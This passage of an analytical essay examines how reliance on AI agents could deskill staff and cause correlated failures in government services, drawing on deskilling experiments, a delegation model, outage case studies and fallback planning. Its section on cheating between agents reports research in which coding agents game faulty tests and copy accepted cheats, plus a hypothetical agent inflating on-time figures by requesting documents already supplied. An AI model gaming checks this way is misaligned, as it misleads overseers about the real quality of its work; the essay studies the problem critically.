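People who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, but scored 26 percentage points higher. But the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so they may have scored higher partly because they were more curious. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm than chatbots, because people don't have to think about what to ask. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) supports this. It reports that coding agents made programmers more productive but harmed their understanding.

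*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, some with help from GPT-5, and then everyone did three more without it. Those who had used AI solved 57% of the last three, compared with 74% for those who hadn't. But the researchers had excluded people who got too few of the early problems right, and AI had helped weaker participants avoid exclusion. When they fixed this in a second experiment, the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% with prior AI help, 77% without). In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the gap was 13 points.

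In the second experiment, people who said they mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. The people who asked for answers also skipped more problems. Participants received a flat fee and knew they wouldn't be penalized for wrong answers, so some of them may have stopped trying once the work got harder. The final problems also came right after participants lost access to the AI, and Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effect would have lasted even a few hours.

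*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) warns that experiments like these don't establish durable skill loss, and cites one that found no decline after people stopped using AI. The experiments do agree fairly well on what protects learning. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked for help more often when it cost them less, and that those who asked did worse once help was gone. How much they still reasoned for themselves seemed to matter more than how often they asked.

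*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) similarly argues that AI's effect on skills depends on how people use it. It notes that AI that withholds answers can prevent skill loss, but that studies haven't yet found that people learn more with it than without AI. This suggests that a trainee in a benefits office could safely ask an AI model to explain the rules, but should decide many claims without seeing the model's answer first.

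### A model of skill and delegation

None of these studies lasted long enough to show what happens over decades. Park and colleagues try to work this out with two equations. H is people's skill, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), D is the share of the work they delegate, and K is the AI's ability as a share of a human expert's. Skill changes over time as follows:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part is learning. People learn only from work they still do themselves (1 − D), they learn faster if they already have some skill (H), and they slow down as they approach mastery (1 − H). The small number ε lets people with no skill start learning. The second part is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. The constants α and β set how fast people learn and forget. If everyone delegates at the same rate, delegation changes like this:

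dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

People delegate more when the AI is better than they are (K − H) and when others delegate. The constants γ and δ set the strength of these two effects.

When K is below 1, this system has two stable states. People either have full skill and delegate nothing, or have no skill and delegate everything. Societies in between drift towards one or the other. With Park and colleagues' baseline constants, the boundary between the two outcomes passes through 77% skill and 27% delegation when K is 0.5 (the AI is half as good as an expert), and through 96% skill and 6% delegation when K is 0.9. So as AI improves, a skilled society can delegate much less before it slides into dependence.

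Park and colleagues then simulate 100 people with some random variation. Average skill stays above 0.8 while K is below 0.8, but drops to 0.59 when K is 0.85 and to 0.16 when K is 0.9. They put the threshold at about 0.85, where skill declines most steeply. When they change the constants, the threshold stays between 0.82 and 0.92.

They also find that when K is 0.9, requiring people to do 20% of the work without AI preserves 92% more skill. An AI that is out of service a quarter of the time leaves people with 2.7 times as much skill as one that never fails, because people have to practise during the outages.

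### Problems with the model

The idea behind the model is reasonable, but the evidence for its numbers is poor. Park and colleagues estimate the rate of forgetting from four fields: colonoscopy, school mathematics, navigation and flying. For each field, they take one measured decline and calculate the rate that would produce it. This method would fit any decline perfectly, as they more or less acknowledge. For pilots, they treat a 38% failure rate as a 38% loss of skill, though many pilots could fail a test after getting only slightly worse.

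The estimates also leave out learning. The Polish doctors still did 47% of their later examinations without AI, and in the full equation this practice would offset some of the forgetting. With the learning rate Park and colleagues assume for these estimates (α = 1), the doctors would have lost about 4% of their skill. With the rate in the main simulations (0.05), they would have lost about 19%. The actual drop in detection was 21%, so how well the equation fits the colonoscopy study depends on the learning rate, which the study didn't measure.

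Park and colleagues' broadest test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Their model fits 102 results from 15 countries well with only three constants. But it uses internet adoption to represent delegation, and a teenager who uses the internet doesn't necessarily delegate any mathematics to it. The average score in richer countries fell by 28 points between 2003 and 2022, with 17 of those points lost after 2018, a period that includes the pandemic school closures. The researchers accept that the data can't prove that technology caused the decline.

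Park and colleagues get the threshold from the simulation and call it a hypothesis. In the equations, a fully skilled society that delegates almost nothing stays that way for any K below 1. The simulation starts with skill at about 80% and delegation at 10%, and a different start could move the threshold. Park and colleagues also estimate K from exam and benchmark scores. By that estimate, GPT-4 would have crossed the threshold in March 2023, but passing a bar exam falls far short of showing that an AI can run a law office.

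The second equation also leaves out managers and laws. In the model, people delegate more whenever the AI is better than they are, but a benefits agency can require officials to handle certain claims however good its AI agents are.

The 92% improvement from practice raises average skill only from 0.159 to 0.305, where 1 is full skill, so people would still have lost more than two-thirds of their skill. Even if they did 40% of the work without AI, their skill would reach only 0.53. If the model were right, one day a week without AI would be far too little for an office that wanted its staff to be able to take over from the AI.

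Park and colleagues are most pessimistic about relearning. They write that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover, but their own equation gives a much shorter time. Suppose a decade is 100 steps of the model, and people delegate everything for that long. With the baseline constants, their skill falls from 100% to 5%. If the AI then disappears and they do all the work themselves, they get back to 50% in about 55 steps, or five and a half years.

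Even starting from zero skill, people would need only about 92 steps to reach 50%. The paper's supplement gives about 2,000, apparently because the calculation uses the very slow initial learning rate throughout. The main text gives recovery times of 28 to 78 steps. Five and a half years would still be a disaster for people waiting for a benefit, but it is far shorter than centuries.

We can't tell from any of the experiments which figure is closer. To measure relearning, researchers would have to test people before they delegate a task, when the AI is withdrawn, and repeatedly as they return to the work. Pedersen and colleagues came closest to doing this, but they found no clear loss of skill to recover from.

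### Knowledge that nobody adds to

A society could also lose knowledge without anyone forgetting anything. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model people who make decisions using general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of their own circumstances. When people work something out for themselves, they also add a little to shared knowledge. AI advice that suits their circumstances gives them less reason to do so. Each person may decide better today, but fewer people contribute to what everyone will know later. If the advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back their effort, shared knowledge eventually collapses.

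Suppose a planning officer spends two days finding out why a street floods. She needs the answer for one application, but she tells her colleagues, who use it for the next thirty. An agent might give her a good recommendation in a minute, based on what officers learned in earlier years. If nobody investigates any more, its recommendations will gradually get worse as the town changes.

This argument is theoretical and depends on people remaining the main source of new knowledge. That is already doubtful in mathematics, given AI's recent proofs, but it is more plausible for problems like a flooded street, where someone has to go and look at the drain. An agency could also protect itself by having its AI agents record what they learn and by sending people out when the records get old.

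### Doubts about widespread deskilling

Sam Gilbert, who studies cognition at University College London, doubts that AI will cause widespread deskilling. In *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?* (Pillay, 2026), he points out that people had similar fears about Google and television, and wants a good argument for why this time is different. He also distinguishes an ability from the incentive to use it. Maps gave people less reason to memorise routes, but people could still memorise them if they had to.

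The experiments partly support him. The people who skipped fraction problems had used AI for only about ten minutes, which is hardly long enough to forget how fractions work, so they had probably become less willing to make the effort. The Polish doctors may have been less attentive for similar reasons. If so, people could recover much of their performance quickly in a real emergency, because they would have a strong reason to try.

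But Gilbert is talking about basic human abilities, and an office depends on trained ones. Someone with an excellent memory and sound judgment who has never decided a disability claim may not know which medical reports to distrust. Zana Buçinca, who studies how people work with AI, told Pillay that "we're killing the path to become an expert" while we assume that experts will be there to check the AI. Her worry is compatible with Gilbert's view because it is about people who never acquire a skill.

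### What an office knows

An office can lose its ability to do a job even if each of its staff stays competent. Suppose ten officials each handle one step of a housing benefit claim, and only the one who set up the process knows why the rent check has to come before the income check. If she retires, the other nine can still do their own steps but may not be able to rebuild the process after a failure. Conversely, an office could lose several of its best people and recover within months if it had clear manuals, past cases to learn from and a working training scheme.

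The model by Park and colleagues is most useful on the question of relearning. Its constant ε stands for what people can learn when they have almost no skill left, which they link to training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.25 cuts recovery from 78 steps to 28. The exact figures don't mean much, but they illustrate how much faster people might relearn a job when they don't have to rediscover how to do it.

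Relearning may be limited most by a shortage of teachers. Suppose an experienced official can train two newcomers a year, each of whom can then do the same. An office that still had 20 experienced officials would have 60 after one year and 180 after two. An office that had kept only two would need four years to reach 162. If it had kept none, it would have to borrow teachers from another agency or persuade retired officials to come back.

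Training also depends on suitable work for beginners. Offices often teach people on simple cases, which are the first a manager would give to an agent. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) describes an early example from software, where generative AI is disrupting Google Summer of Code, a programme that brings newcomers into open-source projects. The paper argues that this makes mentors more important.

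AI may also help with training. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who used AI early in their colonoscopy training did better later. The study covered only six doctors and used existing records, so the AI may not have been the reason. But an AI that marks a growth on the screen shows beginners what to look for, and they still have to steer the camera and remove the growth themselves. A trainee gets no comparable practice when an agent decides a whole claim by itself.

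## Would AI-run systems fail together and without warning?

An office that has lost its own experts can borrow some from another agency, but only if that agency isn't in trouble at the same time and somebody notices that the office needs help. AI agents could undermine both conditions, because many agencies may rely on the same few models, and an AI agent's wrong decisions can look just like its right ones.

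### Perrow's two conditions

In 1979 more than half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Four things had gone wrong. Three had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four on its own. Together, they produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training. The rest of the core might have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours later hadn't worked out what was happening.

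The sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory of "normal accidents" on this case and summarises the theory in an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*. He argues that serious accidents are rare but inevitable in systems that meet two conditions. The first is that their parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw. Perrow calls such systems "complex", a narrower use of the word than Tainter's, since an organisation can have thousands of rules that interact predictably. The second is tight coupling, which means that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. A tightly coupled system has little spare time, staff or equipment, and often only one way to do the job.

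Most government offices do not meet both of Perrow's conditions. He classes the post office and motor vehicle licensing as predictable and loosely coupled. Welfare agencies have less predictable interactions but are also loosely coupled. However, he lists banking and hospitals among the systems that meet both conditions. AHRQ PSNet, an American patient-safety website, similarly notes that many health care organisations are complex in Perrow's sense but only hospitals are tightly coupled.

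A welfare agency is loosely coupled partly because it is slow. Suppose a tax office sends out a file that lists 20,000 people's yearly income as their monthly income. If clerks handled the changes, the file might take weeks to affect anyone's benefits, and somebody would probably notice that many cleaners were listed as earning £250,000 a year. Agents could stop all 20,000 people's benefits, raise their rents and start recovering "overpayments" overnight, even if each agent applied its own rule correctly. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a paper on military automation, likewise describes how automation can remove the time and human intervention that let people deal with surprises.

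The agencies could easily restore some of that time by making agents wait two days before stopping a payment, or halt if they were about to stop far more payments than usual. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that applying Perrow's theory to a particular use of AI requires an account of the actual interactions, and in this example the outcome depends almost entirely on such details.

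Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, consider Perrow too pessimistic for a similar reason. They say the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy (backup parts and extra safety devices), which can make a system harder to understand. Engineers can often achieve the same goals with simpler designs whose parts depend less on one another. Air traffic control is safe largely because it divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far apart, which gives controllers time to correct a mistake.

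Perrow has also been wrong about computers. He warned that programs unable to handle the year 2000 could set off a cascade of failures, but IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) notes that the problem was fixed. Programmers had the advantage, though, of knowing exactly when the fault would occur.

Delegation could make a welfare agency more like a nuclear plant if managers connected many AI agents and treated every delay as waste, but it doesn't have to. Services such as bank payments and hospital admissions can't add delays as freely.

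### What a shared model does to the odds

Suppose ten offices use ten unrelated systems, each of which is down on 1% of days. The chance that all ten are down on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. The average wait for such a day would be about 20 million times the age of the universe. If the offices all switch to one AI model that is down on only 0.1% of days, they fail together about once every 1,000 days.

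| | Ten unrelated systems | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Days each office is down per year | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Total office-days lost per year | 37 | 3.7 |
| Three or more offices down together | Once in 24 years | Once in 2.7 years |
| All ten offices down together | Practically never | Once in 2.7 years |

The shared model cuts the total time lost by 90%, so each manager has a good reason to switch. Only someone responsible for all ten offices can see the danger, which is that no office can help another when the shared model fails. With unrelated systems, at least eight offices are almost always working and can help the others.

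But 10⁻²⁰ is far too low an estimate for the old arrangement, because the offices already share power lines and telephone networks. If a failure of one of these stops all ten offices on one day in 10,000, they all stop together about every 27 years, however different their software is. Sharing a model then makes a joint failure roughly ten times as likely, which is a serious increase but much smaller than the first calculation suggests.

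A model that keeps working but makes bad decisions can do harm for much longer than an outage, because an outage is obvious. An auditor could spot one office that started refusing 8% more claims than its neighbours. But if all ten offices used the same faulty model, refusals would rise everywhere, and the auditor could compare them only with earlier years, when the claimants and the economy were different.

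### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Buying models from different companies protects offices from bad decisions only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% of the time. On a larger set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but more accurate models also tended to share errors even when different companies had built them.

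Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two students who both got a question wrong would also agree more often than chance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in pattern. For human forecasters, the figure is typically 0.1 to 0.3. The human figures come from earlier research, and GPT-4o is now an old model, but the gap is large.

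Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuitable for the job, so the figure doesn't measure unfair rejections. But if one model misjudged an applicant, the others would probably have misjudged them too.

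Pooling similar opinions helps as little as pooling similar harvests did in the Chaco example. By the same formula, n judges with an average error correlation of r are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had six leading models judge which of two answers was better and found an average correlation of 0.44, which makes the six worth about 1.9 independent judges. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates and found that 30 answers from different models were worth only 1.65 independent ones.

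However, the choice of models matters a great deal. In the judging experiment, the correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run, was only 0.07. By the same formula, using one of each is worth nearly as much as using all six leading models. The practical gain would be smaller because the open-weight models were less accurate, but an office might do better checking its main model with a weaker, less similar model than with the main model's closest competitor.

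Comparing models in pairs also underestimates how often a whole group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All the models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. Chen's estimate from the similarity between pairs was 2.1%, so joint failures were about 2.5 times as common as expected. The ratio is uncertain because it is based on only 17 such problems, and a wrong answer key would look just like a shared error. Still, an office with four suppliers should test all four models on the same cases and count how often they all fail.

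None of these experiments used real benefit claims. The closest to administrative work is *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models. The best model answered 90.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly, but when the models wrote their own answers, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness. Only about half of the legal rules they cited were correct. Answers that seemed relevant to the question were often wrong, so a reader without legal training would have had little warning of the errors. The models could not use the internet or a legal database, though a real office would probably provide such access.

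### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could run tests on its code. One test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or stop and report the fault.

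Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and shared a record of their code, in which any code that passed the tests was labelled as accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated as well. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. One explanation is that agents learned from the record how to pass the test, regardless of how the cheat was labelled.

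Warnings worked much better when they came early. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't label the cheat, compared with 82% if the record had already labelled it as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 other agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

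A permit office could have a similar problem. Suppose its agents must decide applications within ten days, but the clock stops whenever they ask for a missing document. One agent starts asking for documents that applicants have already sent. The software marks its cases as on time, and other agents use them as examples. The manager would see better figures while the service got worse. Human officials game targets too, but the practice could spread to every agent that shares the record within an afternoon.

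There are good reasons not to assume this will happen. All of Vaid's tasks involved programming, most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so choosing a particular supplier does not guarantee that agents won't cheat.

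Clearing an agent's memory may help more. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted and continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen one accepted. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

The best-known recent common-cause failure, which didn't involve AI agents, began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. According to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, the company withdrew it after 78 minutes. By then, about 8.5 million machines had crashed, many of them restarting over and over. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* notes that this was under 1% of all Windows devices, but the crashes still caused major disruption at hospitals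 and airlines. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that many systems came back within hours and about 99% were online ten days later.

Withdrawing the update quickly did little good because it had already spread. If CrowdStrike had first sent it to 1% of the 8.5 million machines that crashed and waited two hours, only about 85,000 would have crashed. The Hacker News (2024) quotes the company's explanation that a "confluence" of several shortcomings caused the crash. Although this resembles one of Perrow's normal accidents, he distinguishes those from failures that ordinary care, such as a gradual release, could have prevented.

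An AI company that runs its model on its own computers can likewise change it for every customer at once. Customers might find a bad change harder to notice, because the model probably wouldn't crash. It might instead start applying "unable to work" more strictly in disability claims. A gradual release would catch this only if somebody compared the new model's decisions with the old one's on the same claims.

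### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency all had outages. The aviation failure stopped flights across the country for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that the government saw "zero" indication that the outages were connected, though many people suspected they were. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said that neither AI nor agents had caused its outage.

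Clusters like this can happen by chance. If outages this prominent occurred at random 100 times a year, there would be a week with seven or more in about one year in six. Once outages are in the news, journalists also look harder for them, and a fault in Marriott's sign-in page might have gone unreported in a quieter week.

AI may have played an indirect part in the NSA's outage. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) describes three days of problems on an internal network that the agency uses for classified messages. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed security patches to PHP, a programming language used by websites worldwide, and said that some systems did "not come back up" after patching. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that AI had helped find flaws in PHP, and that their discovery led to urgent calls for updates.

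The link to AI is uncertain because, as Matishak wrote in an earlier article, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, nobody yet knew whether AI or a person had found the flaw. The NSA called the work "scheduled routine maintenance", so it is also unclear how rushed its staff were. The agency's intelligence work reportedly continued throughout.

Even so, the episode suggests that AI could cause failures in systems that don't use it. When AI finds a serious flaw in common software, thousands of organisations have to patch it in the same few days, and a bad patch can stop many of them at once. Releasing the patch gradually would limit that damage but leave some machines exposed for longer. Google has reported that hackers now use AI to study a patch and work out which flaw it fixes. An agency that spends two weeks testing a patch may therefore give attackers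 two weeks to break in. The pressure to patch quickly removes the spare time that keeps a system loosely coupled.

### Faster repairs, proofs and a mix of suppliers

Agents might also prevent failures or shorten them. Suppose a shared system fails once a year. If people take three days to repair it, the system is down 0.8% of the time. If agents can repair it in an hour, downtime falls to about 0.01%. Fast repairs could therefore make up for a large increase in the number of failures.

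The evidence that AI can find faults is good, but the evidence that it can repair them is weaker. AI helped to uncover the flaws in PHP and another in Java, a language many large companies depend on, and Vaid's reviewer caught nearly every cheat. But Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is "not quite as good" at fixing bugs as at exploiting them, and none of these accounts of the November outages describes an agent shortening one. A repair agent would also be useless if it ran on the model that had failed, and it could misunderstand the problem in the same way that model did. The trained operators at Three Mile Island did not see what was wrong until a newcomer noticed it.

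Machine-checked proofs can rule out memory errors like the one behind the CrowdStrike crash. But Dulac and colleagues point out that accidents also happen when every part works as its designers intended. In the example of the mistaken tax file, each agent's software could have been proved to follow its rules, and 20,000 people would still have lost their benefits.

Using a mix of suppliers has the clearest record of limiting outages. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* confirms that the faulty update did not affect computers running Linux or macOS, so an organisation with a mix of systems would have kept some of them running. Suppose an office can use either of two AI suppliers, each down on 0.1% of days. If their outages are unrelated, both will be down together about once in 2,700 years. If a tenth of each supplier's outages come from a cause that also stops the other, such as a shared data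 centre, both will be down together about once in 27 years, which is still a tenth as often as a single supplier would be down.

Mixing suppliers does less to prevent bad decisions. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 everyday calculations and found correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 between their results, so one model could sometimes catch another's mistakes. Chen found that, among models of similar quality, more varied groups did better. But *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which combining models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. It also warns that models from different companies may still be similar, because companies train on much of the same public text and sometimes build on the same earlier models.

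A second supplier also adds complexity and expense, since an office needs another contract, more testing and staff who know both systems. It can introduce new faults too, as safety devices sometimes do. In 1966, a piece of metal added to a Michigan reactor as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

Dulac and colleagues note that shipbuilders can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. Similarly, an agency doesn't have to find every flaw its suppliers share if it can keep essential services running without those suppliers.

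## Could a society keep going, or recover, if its AI systems failed?

If AI agents let a society run many more institutions than people could run alone, its fallbacks have to cover those extra institutions too if the AI fails, or the society has to be able to give up the extra institutions quickly.

### How much a failure would cost

In the earlier example, AI halved the cost of each unit of complexity to 0.5. At its new best level of 100 units, the society gained 100 a year and spent 50, so it had 50 left over. If the AI failed and people could still do the work as well as they used to, the unit cost would return to 1 and nothing would be left over. If they had lost so much skill that the unit cost rose to 1.5, the society would spend 150 to gain 100 and fall 50 short every year.

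The damage depends on how long the AI is unavailable. Even at the higher unit cost, a month without AI uses up only what the society saves in a normal month. If the AI never comes back, the society has to become simpler. At a unit cost of 1.5, it runs at a loss until its complexity falls from 100 to about 44.

| Units of complexity cut per year | Years until the society breaks even | Total shortfall by then |
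|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.1 | 265 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 133 |
| 25 | 2.2 | 53 |
| 50 | 1.1 | 27 |

A society that had saved its whole surplus for two years would have 100 in reserve. It would get through if it could cut 25 units a year, but not if it could cut only 10. Relearning would help too. If the society made no cuts, but practice steadily brought the unit cost back to 1 over five years, the total shortfall would be 125.

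Real cuts would probably go worse, because the example assumes that the society always gives up its least useful institutions first. A government in an emergency may instead cut whatever has the weakest defenders. Yearly totals also don't show the harm from short interruptions to urgent services. A tax office can catch up after a week's interruption, but stroke patients need treatment immediately. A society that lost more than half its complexity in two years would look much like one that had collapsed, even if its government had planned every cut, as with Byzantium in the seventh century.

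### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

No country has yet lost AI agents that it depended on, so the best evidence comes from failures of ordinary computer systems.

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, operators at a Ukrainian electricity company saw their cursors move by themselves and switch off substations. Attackers had broken into three regional companies, and they cut off about 225,000 customers by opening the breakers at more than 50 substations. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) describes how the attackers also tried to slow the repairs by disabling the devices that let control rooms operate the breakers remotely, wiping computers and jamming a call centre with fake calls. The companies sent engineers to work the substations by hand and restored power within six hours.

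This was a good fallback because the equipment still had manual controls, the companies still had people who could use them, and one visit could reconnect thousands of homes. But the companies were still running the substations by hand more than two months later. An emergency arrangement may therefore have to last far longer than the disruption the public notices.

*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, a security training organisation, and E-ISAC, an information-sharing centre for the electricity industry, rates the resulting outage as minor on a national scale. It advises other companies to keep spare parts, rehearse cutting off remote access, and involve the people who run the grid in planning how to restore it. It also suggests that companies arrange to help one another, though this would work less well if they all used the same equipment and attackers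 disabled it everywhere.

### The fire in South Korea's data centre

On 26 September 2025, a lithium battery exploded at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea. The fire burned for nearly 22 hours and stopped 709 government systems. Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days* describes delayed post, disrupted cremation bookings and officials who had to use private messaging apps because their email was down.

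Recovery was slow, though the government concentrated on the most important systems. After nearly a week, only 17% of the systems then known to have failed were working, according to Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*. On 13 October, 40% of all the failed systems and 77.5% of the top-priority ones were working, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Computer System Recovery Rate Reaches 40%*. All 40 top-priority systems were running by 31 October, the newspaper reported that day, five weeks after the failure. The last of the 709 failed systems came back on 29 December. The 858 terabytes of officials' working files had no backup and were lost.

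Some offices managed well in the meantime. Arriving passengers couldn't enter their address on the online arrival card, so immigration officers typed it in for them, according to *Korea's E-Arrival Card System Fully Operational* (Ministry of Justice, 2025). The disease control agency lost its system for collecting reports of infectious diseases for about a month. It took urgent reports by telephone and, within a day, used a commercial service to set up online forms for most other diseases, asking only for essential information. For the diseases the agency later checked, the forms had captured 3,913 cases, about 95% of the 4,098 in the restored system. Laboratories confirmed some of the missing cases only later.

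The agency fell back on simpler software, and an office that lost its AI agents could often do the same. Its databases and spreadsheets might still work, which would make the failure much milder than a fire. But the staff would need records they could open and understand without an agent, and they would need to know how to do the job themselves. The health workers who filled in the Korean forms already knew how to report a case of measles.

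After the fire, South Korea's parliament approved 392 billion won, about $270 million, for emergency equipment, better recovery systems and the gradual relocation of the ageing data centre.

### Hospitals on paper

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock an organisation's files and demand money to unlock them. *Hacked to Pieces?*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, examined 74 attacks on 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. It compared each hospital before and during the attack with hospitals elsewhere in the same state. According to the published results, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), the hospitals treated 17–24% fewer patients in the first week and recovered within three weeks. However, deaths among patients who were already in hospital when the attack began rose by 34–38%. If 30 in every 1,000 such patients would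 normally have died, about 41 did.

The hospitals kept most of their work going, but it became more dangerous for patients. The figures cover only patients on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for older people, and younger patients may have fared better.

In an earlier version of the study, McGlave and colleagues also found that nearby hospitals took in most of the patients who would have gone to the hospital under attack, without more deaths among the patients they admitted. But *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which the share of people who survived a cardiac arrest outside hospital with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% at hospitals near one under attack. These are a small group of patients for whom minutes matter, so the drop doesn't contradict the broader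 average. In both cases, the nearby hospitals could help only because their own computers worked. If every hospital in a region relied on the same AI model and it failed, patients couldn't go to a nearby hospital that was working normally.

Ireland came close to such a failure in May 2021, when a cyberattack hit its public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE). The attackers encrypted 80% of the HSE's computer systems, according to the US health department. The HSE switched off the rest to contain the damage, and staff across the country went back to pen and paper. The Irish Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) reports that five radiotherapy centres stopped treatment and that private hospitals took over urgent cases. The HSE needed 130 days to restore nearly all its systems, and it permanently lost some records.

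Recovery would have taken even longer if the attackers hadn't released the key to the files after six days. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), which the HSE commissioned, found that the service copied its backups to offline tape only from time to time and would probably have lost a lot of data without the key. The service also had no list of which medical systems to restore first, so its teams couldn't start with the most urgent work.

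*Impact of trauma hospital ransomware attack on surgical residency training* surveyed surgeons at an American trauma centre that went back to paper when it lost its electronic records for two months. It found that the less training junior surgeons had, the more paper orders stressed them. Senior surgeons noticed that the juniors were unprepared and put more effort into teaching them. The survey had only 29 respondents and measured stress, not mistakes, but the results fit the worry that a fallback can depend on older staff who remember the previous system.

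A London intensive care unit lost its computer records for eight hours and switched to paper in an orderly way. Lalmahomed, West and colleagues (2019) explain in *Lessons learnt implementing a business continuity plan in critical care* that the unit had prepared offline charts that staff could print from designated computers. But the hospital lacked a general plan, and staff took longer to work out what had failed. Clinicians in *Insights From a Clinically Orientated Workshop on Health Care Cybersecurity* remembered much more chaotic switches to paper, during night shifts when nobody seemed to be in charge.

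### What an office could do beforehand

An office that has delegated most of its work to agents can't expect to do all of it by hand if the agents fail. In an earlier example, agents decided 500,000 cases a year, and the 20 remaining officers could have decided 20,000. If the agents stopped for three weeks, nearly 28,000 cases would pile up. Even if the agents returned with 25% more capacity than the normal caseload requires, they would take almost 12 weeks to clear the backlog.

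The office could do much better with simpler emergency rules. Each case takes an officer about two hours under the normal rules, but it might take ten minutes if officers checked only a claimant's identity and income, paid a standard amount and corrected it later. The same 20 people could then handle about half of the cases as they arrived. Some payments would be wrong, but a wrong payment is usually easier to fix than a missed rent payment. The Korean disease agency did something similar when it asked only for essential information. An office has to write such rules beforehand, though, because its officials may not have the legal power to invent them during an emergency.

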